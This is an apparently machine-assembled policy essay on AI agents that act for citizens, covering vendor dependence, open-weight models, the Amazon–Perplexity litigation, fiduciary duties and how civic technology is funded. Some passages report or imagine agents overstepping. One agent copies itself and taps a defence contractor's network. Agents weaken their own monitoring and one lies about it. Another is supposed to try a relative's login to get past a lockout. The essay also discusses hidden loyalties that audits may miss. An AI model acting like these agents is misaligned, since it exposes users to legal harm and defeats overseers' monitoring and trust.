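An agent depends on several parts that different people may control. Replacing one part doesn't help if the others still belong to a company whose aims differ from the user's.

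| Layer | Who could interfere | What they could do | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer | Withdraw it, or train it to favour somebody | Open-weight models, outside audits |
| Hosting | Whoever runs the computers | Read the user's files or cut her off | Local or encrypted processing, a second host |
| Memory and logs | The agent's supplier | Share them, or keep them when she leaves | Portable memory, logs that she holds |
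| Websites | The site's owner | Block the agent or close her account | Credentials, rules against blocking |
| Legal permission | Legislators and courts | Make it unlawful for her agent to act | A legal right to use an agent |

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it, but their copies keep any bias the developer trained into it. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that Chinese models have to follow the Chinese government's content rules, though people could get around this censorship when the paper was written.

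An auditor can test for simple favouritism. In the case of the van, she could give the agent 500 choices between two equally good firms, one of them the supplier's business partner, and vary the details and the order. An unbiased agent should pick the partner about 250 times. If it picks the partner 290 times, bias is a much better explanation than luck, which would produce a result that far from 250 in fewer than one in a thousand such audits.

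This test would miss the kind of secretly loyal model that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, because auditors can't try every person or situation that might trigger the loyalty. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it if the developer also let them examine the training data and the records of who changed the model. Publishing the weights lets more people look for a hidden loyalty, but nobody can yet guarantee they would find it.

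The company that runs an agent's computers can usually read what the agent reads, and a government can order the company to hand over the files. Running the model at home would avoid this, but the best open-weight models are far too large. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly fifty times as much as a laptop with 32 gigabytes has.

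A program on the user's own computer may also be less private than it looks. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's machine, but when its assistant shops for the user, it sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. To judge how private a program is, the user therefore needs to know where the model runs as well as where the program does.

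Kapoor and colleagues suggest an encrypted private cloud as an alternative. Special chips in a data centre can keep a user's data encrypted while the model works on it, so the centre's staff can't read it. The staff can still switch the service off, but if the model is open-weight, the user could move to another host that runs it, provided she had arranged this in advance.

She has to be able to take her agent's memory with her when she changes supplier. It might contain the history of her deposit dispute, her medical appointments and a note that she prefers to settle by letter. If she can export this only as thousands of pages of raw conversation, a new agent may take a long time to work out what matters. A common format for facts, documents and permissions would make switching much easier. The tenants' association could test this once a year by moving one closed case to a different agent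 and checking whether that agent can answer questions about the case.

Logs of what the agent did are useful when something goes wrong, but an opponent could also use them. The landlord's lawyer might ask a court for the record in which 30 tenants said they would accept half. The association could keep its logs on its own encrypted storage and set a rule, before any dispute begins, to delete the interviews once it no longer needs them. This protects the members from a supplier that sells or leaks data, but a court could still order the association to hand over the records.

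### What independence costs

Open-weight models are usually a few months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by looking up when closed models first reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days.

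The delay is longer on some kinds of work. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that the delay in cybersecurity is six to seven months. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found an average delay of four months on its index of general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

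Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A citizens' agent will mostly face problems that aren't in any public test, so the longer estimate may be a better guide for its users.

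For a deposit claim, even a ten-month delay probably makes little difference, since last winter's best models could already write a good demand letter. A delay matters more in a long negotiation, or when a newer agent is trying to trick the older one.

The price need not be higher. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the developer's price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $10 per million written, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A case that requires the agent to read 500,000 tokens and write 50,000 costs $1.50 with Kimi and $3 with Opus. But to get Kimi's price, the user has to send her files to Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed it. She may have to pay a different host more for privacy, and somebody has to install updates and fix faults that a platform would handle.

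One sensible compromise is to have a small model at home remove names and bank details before a larger model elsewhere works on the case. This can't protect private details the larger model needs to assess the case. A tenant can hide her account number, for example, but not the medical evidence she wants assessed.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An otherwise independent agent can still be useless if websites block it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has become a test of whether a user may send an agent to a site whose owner objects. Both companies sell AI agents, so the case is partly a dispute between competitors, but the outcome will affect anyone who wants an agent to use a company's website on her behalf.

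Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Comet's assistant entered anyway through customers' own accounts, without sending the label that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon first suspended customers' accounts and then reversed that decision, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

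Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out. The judge relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

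On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission. He concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, because the assistant was a tool and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed without discussion that the company itself had entered.

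The judges also worried that, under Amazon's argument, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it hack, although they had only shopped in their own accounts. Amazon had complained that the agent might not find customers the best price or product, but the judges thought this was weak evidence of serious harm. They added that an order against Perplexity would reduce consumer choice.

For citizens' agents, this ruling is useful but narrow. The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws, and did not say that a site must admit agents. Smith wrote that the ruling applied only to those laws and to the facts before the court, and left other legal claims open. According to a footnote, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users.

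The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because Smith's ruling depends on what those servers do and leaves room for a different result on new facts. The dispute is now back before the lower court.

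The evening before, Amazon had blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta. Customers who sent it shopping saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

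Some of Amazon's complaints are reasonable. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent never sees a password. Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which a customer might consider an advantage. If an agent does identify itself, the site can easily block it, so agents that identify themselves will be at the greatest disadvantage unless the site has some duty to let them in.

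Kapoor and colleagues' proposals would address both sides of this problem if governments adopted them together. Agents would have to show a credential, and a large platform could turn away only those that lacked one or misbehaved. The platform could still limit how many pages an agent opens per minute, as long as it applied the same limit to its own agents. Such a rule could apply first to public offices, because a tenant can switch to another shop but has only one housing office.

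Until then, the user takes most of the risk. IAPP argues that taking action against the people who deploy an agent may be more legally appropriate than suing its supplier, since a principal is normally liable for what an agent does on her behalf. The user could also lose her account on a site. That is a nuisance if she only shops there, but if she receives her benefits through the account, she should check the site's terms before sending an agent there.

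### What a duty of loyalty would add

The law already requires loyalty from some people who act for others. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests first, keep her secrets, and avoid conflicts of interest unless she knows about them and consents. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent's credential could certify that it owes its principal a duty of this kind. Software has no money and can't be sued, so in practice the duty would have to bind the company that supplies the agent.

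A fiduciary duty would make a difference in the case of the van. Under an ordinary contract, the tenant might have to show that the supplier broke its terms and that she lost money as a result, and those terms may well allow paid recommendations. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts can make a fiduciary give up a secret commission even if the client can't prove a loss. This rule suits agents because their users rarely know what deal they would otherwise have got.

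The duty would be hard to apply when one company serves both sides. A law firm normally can't represent a landlord and his tenant in the same dispute. But a few companies supply the models for most agents, so the same rule would leave many tenants without an agent. A workable version might bar the supplier from passing information between the two agents or giving either one hidden instructions, though the landlord could still pay for a better model.

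A supplier also can't guarantee that its agent will be loyal. Kapoor and colleagues say this problem is far from solved, since agents can misunderstand instructions or follow them in ways nobody wanted. A fair duty would require the supplier to test its agent, disclose conflicts of interest and correct known faults, but wouldn't make it liable for every bad result, just as a lawyer isn't liable for every lost case.

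### Where loyalty has to stop

A good lawyer refuses some of a client's requests, and a good agent should too. It may keep quiet about the lowest offer the tenant would accept, which she is entitled to keep secret, but it may not alter the date on a photograph or invent a witness. The difference between withholding information and deceiving is easy to state in a negotiation, but an agent trying hard to win may slide from one to the other, for example by hinting at a rival offer that doesn't exist.

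Other people's rights also limit what an agent should do for its user. Suppose the landlord's badly built website exposes every tenant's file. The agent should tell its user about the leak and refuse to search her neighbours' files for evidence, even if it would win her case.

Obeying the law is the hardest limit to define. In Egypt, an agent that obeyed every law would refuse to open a banned news site for a reader. But an agent that chose which laws to follow would be frightening in most other situations. Suppliers could refuse to enforce laws that plainly violate human rights, but a company would then decide which laws those are. An open-weight model would leave more of the decision to the reader, who would also bear the risk.

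Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine how a loyal agent might get its user into trouble. A man's agent offers to speed up his slow internet connection, and he taps "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they improve the connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using the network of a nearby defence contractor. He never asked the agents to use that network, and nobody can work out which one decided to do it.

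Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every agent's actions to an identifiable human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. In their scheme, agents would act through a new kind of corporation with a human owner, and the law would recognise an action only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. This would help the FBI and the contractor, but it could also expose people with good reasons to hide their identity, as Wael Ghonim had in Egypt. A credential could instead carry a code in place of a name. An independent body would hold the name and reveal it only on a court's order, though this would protect people only where the courts are independent too.

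### When an agent tries too hard

The imagined agent broke the law because it was too eager to finish its task, and real agents have behaved in similar ways. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its own agents overstepped. In two cases it described in October, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

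An agent pursuing a benefits claim could do something similar without pursuing any goal of its own. If the website locks its user out after three wrong passwords, a persistent agent might find her sister's login details in an old email and try those. It would still be working for its user, but she could be accused of fraud and have to wait much longer for her money.

The simplest protection is to give the agent access only to what the task requires, which in this case does not include old family emails. The agent should also stop and ask when it meets a locked account or a refusal. Asking about every step would be no safer, because people soon approve requests without reading them. For most claims, the agent needs approval only before it sends something in the user's name, spends money, opens a new account or tries to get around a block. The software that enforces these limits should run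 separately from the agent, so that the agent can't switch it off to finish the job.

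## Who pays for citizens' agents and on what terms

An agent and the software that keeps it within its limits both need regular updates, and somebody has to pay for this work for years after launch. The makers of earlier civic tools could often raise money to build something new but struggled to keep it running.

### How funders treated civic technology

Omidyar Network (2012), a philanthropic investor, joined the aid agencies of the United States, Britain and Sweden to start Making All Voices Count, a $45 million fund for web and mobile tools to help people influence their governments. *Appropriating technology for accountability* (McGee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists 178 grants by the end of 2017: 72 for new projects, 38 to expand existing ones, 61 for research and seven for technology hubs. Neither kind of project grant was meant simply to keep a working tool running. A new project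 could get up to £100,000, according to Disrupt Africa's *Grant programme invites applicants from African e-governance startups* (2015).

For *ICT-facilitated accountability and engagement in health systems*, Hrynick and Waldman (2017) interviewed staff from seven of the health projects. One project, Thuthuzela Voices in South Africa, let victims of gender-based violence rate the police, legal and care services they had used. The team realised it needed two apps, one for victims and one for the people who handled their cases, and had to find other donors for the second. A staff member called it "a pipedream" to develop, test and run such a tool properly in 12 months. Another South African project, eThekwini WACs, trained community and health workers to send reports through an app, but their supervisors weren't trained in it and didn't respond. More money might not have solved that problem,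 because political changes had weakened the project's support among senior officials. Project staff also had some reason to blame the funder's timetable rather than their own plans.

FCDO's *Making All Voices Count*, the British government's record of the programme, gives the aim as helping up to 6 million people put their demands to government. The programme could have met this target even if officials had ignored all of those demands.

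Some projects did change services. In Bahawalpur, Pakistan, a local service delivery unit put health workers' records online, and antenatal care reached 31% more women, according to The Communication Initiative's *Supporting Innovation and the Use of Technologies in Accountability Initiatives*. McGee and colleagues found that information tended to improve services where officials already wanted to fix a problem and lacked only the data or capacity.

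The Sunlight Foundation, which created Open States and ran the American version of Politwoops, lost its backers even though its tools were well known. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reports that by 2016 the foundation had gone four years without a new multimillion-dollar grant for operating costs, and that its chairman, Michael Klein, had given it at least $9.5 million since its founding. It had about 20 staff in September 2016, roughly half as many as in early 2014, according to Poynter (2016). NFOIC's *Sunlight Foundation to scale down, possibly merge* reports that it also planned to stop maintaining its government databases.

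Sunlight closed completely in 2020. In *A Note from the Sunlight Foundation's Board Chair*, Klein (2020) explained that so many other groups had taken up Sunlight's work that the board no longer considered the organisation essential. This was partly true, since GovTrack and others were offering similar services. But the board had also failed to find a new director with a convincing plan, so Sunlight probably lacked more than money. Some of its projects survived because other organisations adopted them, and those organisations then had to fund their upkeep.

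The 2025 cuts to American foreign aid were far more abrupt. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, or about 5,200 contracts. Groups that relied on a single American grant could lose it within weeks, however well their project was going. Britain had announced in February that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Both countries had helped to start Making All Voices Count, so even a group funded by two of that programme's original donors could have been in trouble.

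### What the new funds pay for

Foundations and AI companies have since promised much larger sums. Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million to it. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists what the initiative's shared fund had paid for by May 2026. At least nine organisations received $500,000 each, mostly for research, policy work, journalism and guidance about AI. Another $3 million went to a programme that will hold discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. None of the listed grants was for an agent that would press people's claims or examine public records. The member foundations also make their own grants, so the shared fund is only part of their spending.

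The remaining $10 million was for a competition that opened in September 2026. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, paid upfront where possible, and gives priority to open-weight and open-source models. These terms are better than Thuthuzela Voices had, but projects must concern education, work and the economy, or the arts. A union that wanted an agent to find mistakes in its members' pay might qualify, but a residents' group hoping to check its city's contracts probably wouldn't.

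The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company, has funded work much closer to citizens' agents. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. One recipient, JustFix in New York, is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. Another, the Hawaii newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make state legislative records easier to search. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI or none. But the programme has mostly moved on to new groups, since only a few recipients had also received money from the foundation's first $50 million fund in 2025.

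Other commitments could help institutions as much as citizens. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and similar staff. The tools would therefore help people who work for the state, such as parole officers, as well as public defenders, who represent people against it. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. At launch, it planned to support public datasets, open-source tools and ways to measure AI's effects on society. These could make a citizens' agent cheaper to build, but they wouldn't pay for people to contact offices, such as a housing office, on a citizen's behalf.

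People who work in this field describe much the same gap. For *AI and Democracy*, a report for the Packard Foundation, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 funders, researchers, campaigners and technologists. One said funders were good at supporting new ideas with about $100,000 but did "a terrible job" of patiently helping them grow. Another found it much easier to fund a pilot than to help a small company win a government contract afterwards, and wanted some funders to specialise in taking a successful tool from three states to ten. Several were tired of paying for apps that didn't last and would rather strengthen the hospitals, schools and newsrooms that have to use new technology. These are individual opinions from a sample that included many funders, but they closely fit the history of Making All Voices Count.

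### Seven ways to pay for an agent

Grants are only one way to fund citizens' agents. Each source of money suits some kinds of work better than others, and each gives somebody a say over the agent.

| Source | What it can sustain | Whom the agent depends on | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | New tools and, if they choose, years of running costs | A few boards whose priorities may change | ProPublica's investigations |
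| AI companies | Experiments and the use of models | A supplier that the group may need to criticise | JustFix's tools for renters |
| Government budgets | A permanent service for people who can't pay | Politicians whose decisions it may challenge | American civil legal aid |
| User fees | Claims worth much more than the fee | People with money and profitable cases | Claimable's insurance appeals |
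| Membership dues | Staff and routine cases | Members, who may not want to help outsiders | VdK's help with German benefits |
| Levies and settlements | A steady service in one industry, or a single large project | The regulator or court that directs the money | Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Public computing | Models and hosting, but not staff | Whoever runs the computers | Apertus, a Swiss open model |

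A government can fund legal challenges to its own decisions. In the United States, Congress funds the Legal Services Corporation, which pays for lawyers to represent poor people in civil cases, including disputes over public benefits. But in 1996 Congress barred the organisations it supports from bringing class actions. They could still represent clients individually, but they could no longer combine thousands of similar complaints into a single case that an agency would have to take seriously. A government that paid for citizens' agents might be tempted to impose a similar limit.

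Fees give an agent's supplier a reason to please its users, but they don't suit every problem. Paying Claimable's price of about $50 would make sense for someone with a 30% chance of winning $300, but not with a 15% chance. Hardly anyone would pay $50 to report a pothole or examine a road contract, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

Membership dues may be the most promising source of funding for groups that want to stay independent. VdK, the German social association, has more than two million members and uses their dues to advise them on benefits and represent them in the social courts. This is the kind of private reward that Olson thought large groups needed, and the same members can support VdK's campaigns. Such an organisation takes a long time to build, though, and people in the most serious financial trouble may be unable to afford even small dues.

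Charging companies to fund a service for citizens can also change how they handle complaints. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service decides customers' complaints against banks and insurers at no charge to the customer. The companies pay an annual levy and, beyond a free allowance, a fee for each case, even if they win. This gives a bank a reason to settle a good claim before it reaches the ombudsman. But the bank may also pay a bad claim to avoid the fee, and agents could exploit this by filing thousands of weak complaints. A regulator funding citizens' agents this way could charge companies only for the complaints they lose, though its income would then fall if they started treating customers better. Money from a legal settlement would not fall in this way, but it usually comes only once.

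Public computing would reduce an agent's dependence on commercial suppliers. In 2025, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public machine. It is much less capable than the best commercial models, and even with a free model, someone has to pay the people who run the service.

### What the money buys

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher had used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, the $5 million OpenAI has promised to oversight bodies would last about 2,080 researcher-days, or roughly eight years of one person's work. In practice it would buy less AI, because the sum also covers training and technical support. On the institutions' side, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announces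 a single programme worth more than ten times Humanity AI's open call.

Most of what people need from an agent costs far less than AI research, so the citizens' side can do more with its money than these comparisons suggest. Loosemore estimated that his council tax appeal cost about 12p. The computing for a longer case costs about $1.50 at Kimi's list price, so $5 million would pay for about 3.3 million such cases.

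Large audits are affordable too. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 disability files of 50,000 tokens each and writes 1,000 tokens about each one. At Kimi's list price this costs about $11,000, which is less than the cost of five days of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher. If the agent flags 1,100 files and an auditor spends fifteen minutes on each, her time costs another $11,000 at $40 an hour. It would be harder for an outside group to get legal access to the files.

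For individual claims, the people cost far more than the computing:

| Help given with each case | Average cost per case | Cases that $5 million covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | $1.50 | 3,300,000 |
| Agent, plus an hour of a person's time in one case out of ten | $5.50 | 910,000 |
| Agent, plus an hour of a person's time in every case | $41.50 | 120,000 |

The second row is probably a better use of the money than the first if the agent can identify which cases need a person's help. A funder who wanted impressive numbers would choose the first row, but many of those 3.3 million people would get a standard reply and have nobody to help them with the next step. Computing costs would matter more in a long negotiation, where a rich company could afford a better model and many more attempts.

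### Terms that would prevent old failures

The best-supported condition for a grant is that it pay for people to follow up. In the successful information projects that McGee and colleagues studied, activists who got officials to look at the data and act on it were critical. Many projects had left them out of the original design and added them only when the need became obvious. Peixoto and Fox likewise found more offline work among the platforms that got responses. Neither study was an experiment, and good organisers may have chosen places where officials were already willing. But the two studies covered different sets of projects and had similar findings. Paying someone to contact supervisors might have got some of the unanswered reports at eThekwini WACs answered, or at least revealed early that nobody intended to read them.

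Good evidence also supports judging an agent by what institutions do rather than by how many people use it. Peixoto and Fox showed that a popular platform may get few responses, and The Communication Initiative's summary of the lessons from Making All Voices Count warns that the figures donors need for their own reports can create perverse incentives. Suppose two services each receive $300,000. The first has 50,000 users and gets 400 problems fixed, while the second has 3,000 users and gets 900 fixed. The first looks much better in an annual report, but it spent $750 per problem fixed, compared with $333 for the second.

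Services and institutions can also game a target for responses. A service could take only easy cases, or an institution could mark complaints as resolved without doing anything, as may sometimes have happened with Rio de Janeiro's hotline. The funder should pay someone independent to contact a random sample of users a few months later and ask what happened. Comparing them with people who had similar problems and didn't use the agent would also help. Shevin and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies set most of the measures used to judge AI, and that few independent bodies measure its effects on society.

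There is a strong but less direct case for multi-year core support, which pays for wages, hosting and repairs as well as new features. Thuthuzela Voices' staff said a year was too short, and Sunlight shrank after its large operating grants ended. ProPublica's founding donors, by contrast, promised it about $10 million a year for several years, and it has since become one of the largest nonprofit newsrooms in the United States. Moses (2017), in *Learning to make all voices count*, a study of six groups in the programme, concluded that donors might need to change their grant-making substantially. But nobody has compared similar projects randomly assigned long or short grants, and a long grant can keep a bad tool running. A sensible compromise would be a three-year grant with a review halfway through and at least six months' notice before the money stops. Such notice might have given groups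 that lost American aid time to find another donor or hand over their work, although a government may break a promise to provide it.

The case for having several funders rests mostly on judgement. Thuthuzela Voices could build its second app because it found other donors, but this is only one example. If funders decide separately, having several makes a group less likely to lose all its funding at once. A group with four equal funders, each with a 20% chance of leaving next year, has a less than 0.2% chance of losing all four, compared with 20% for a group with only one. But it has a 59% chance of losing at least one, and it has to write four sets of reports.

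This protection disappears if the funders all act together. One of Shevin and colleagues' interviewees complained that too much collaboration between funders had led to groupthink. Humanity AI's shared fund combines money from many foundations, but a group that depends on it still relies on the decisions of a single committee. There may also be too few donors to support every group. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, had to compete for limited foundation money with the much larger ProPublica and many new local outlets before it shut down, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Income from members or fees would protect a group better than money from another foundation with the same priorities as its existing funders.

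The case for a clause that lets groups change supplier also rests on judgement, since no study has tested whether groups with one last longer. But relying on one supplier is a real risk. CrowdTangle's users had no comparable tool to move to when Meta closed it, and a group that builds its agent around one company's free credits may have to start again when they run out. Donors can reduce this risk by giving cash instead of credits and paying to keep the agent compatible with a second model. For a small tenants' service, the compatibility work might cost a few thousand dollars a year, which a donor who wants to see new features may be reluctant to spend.
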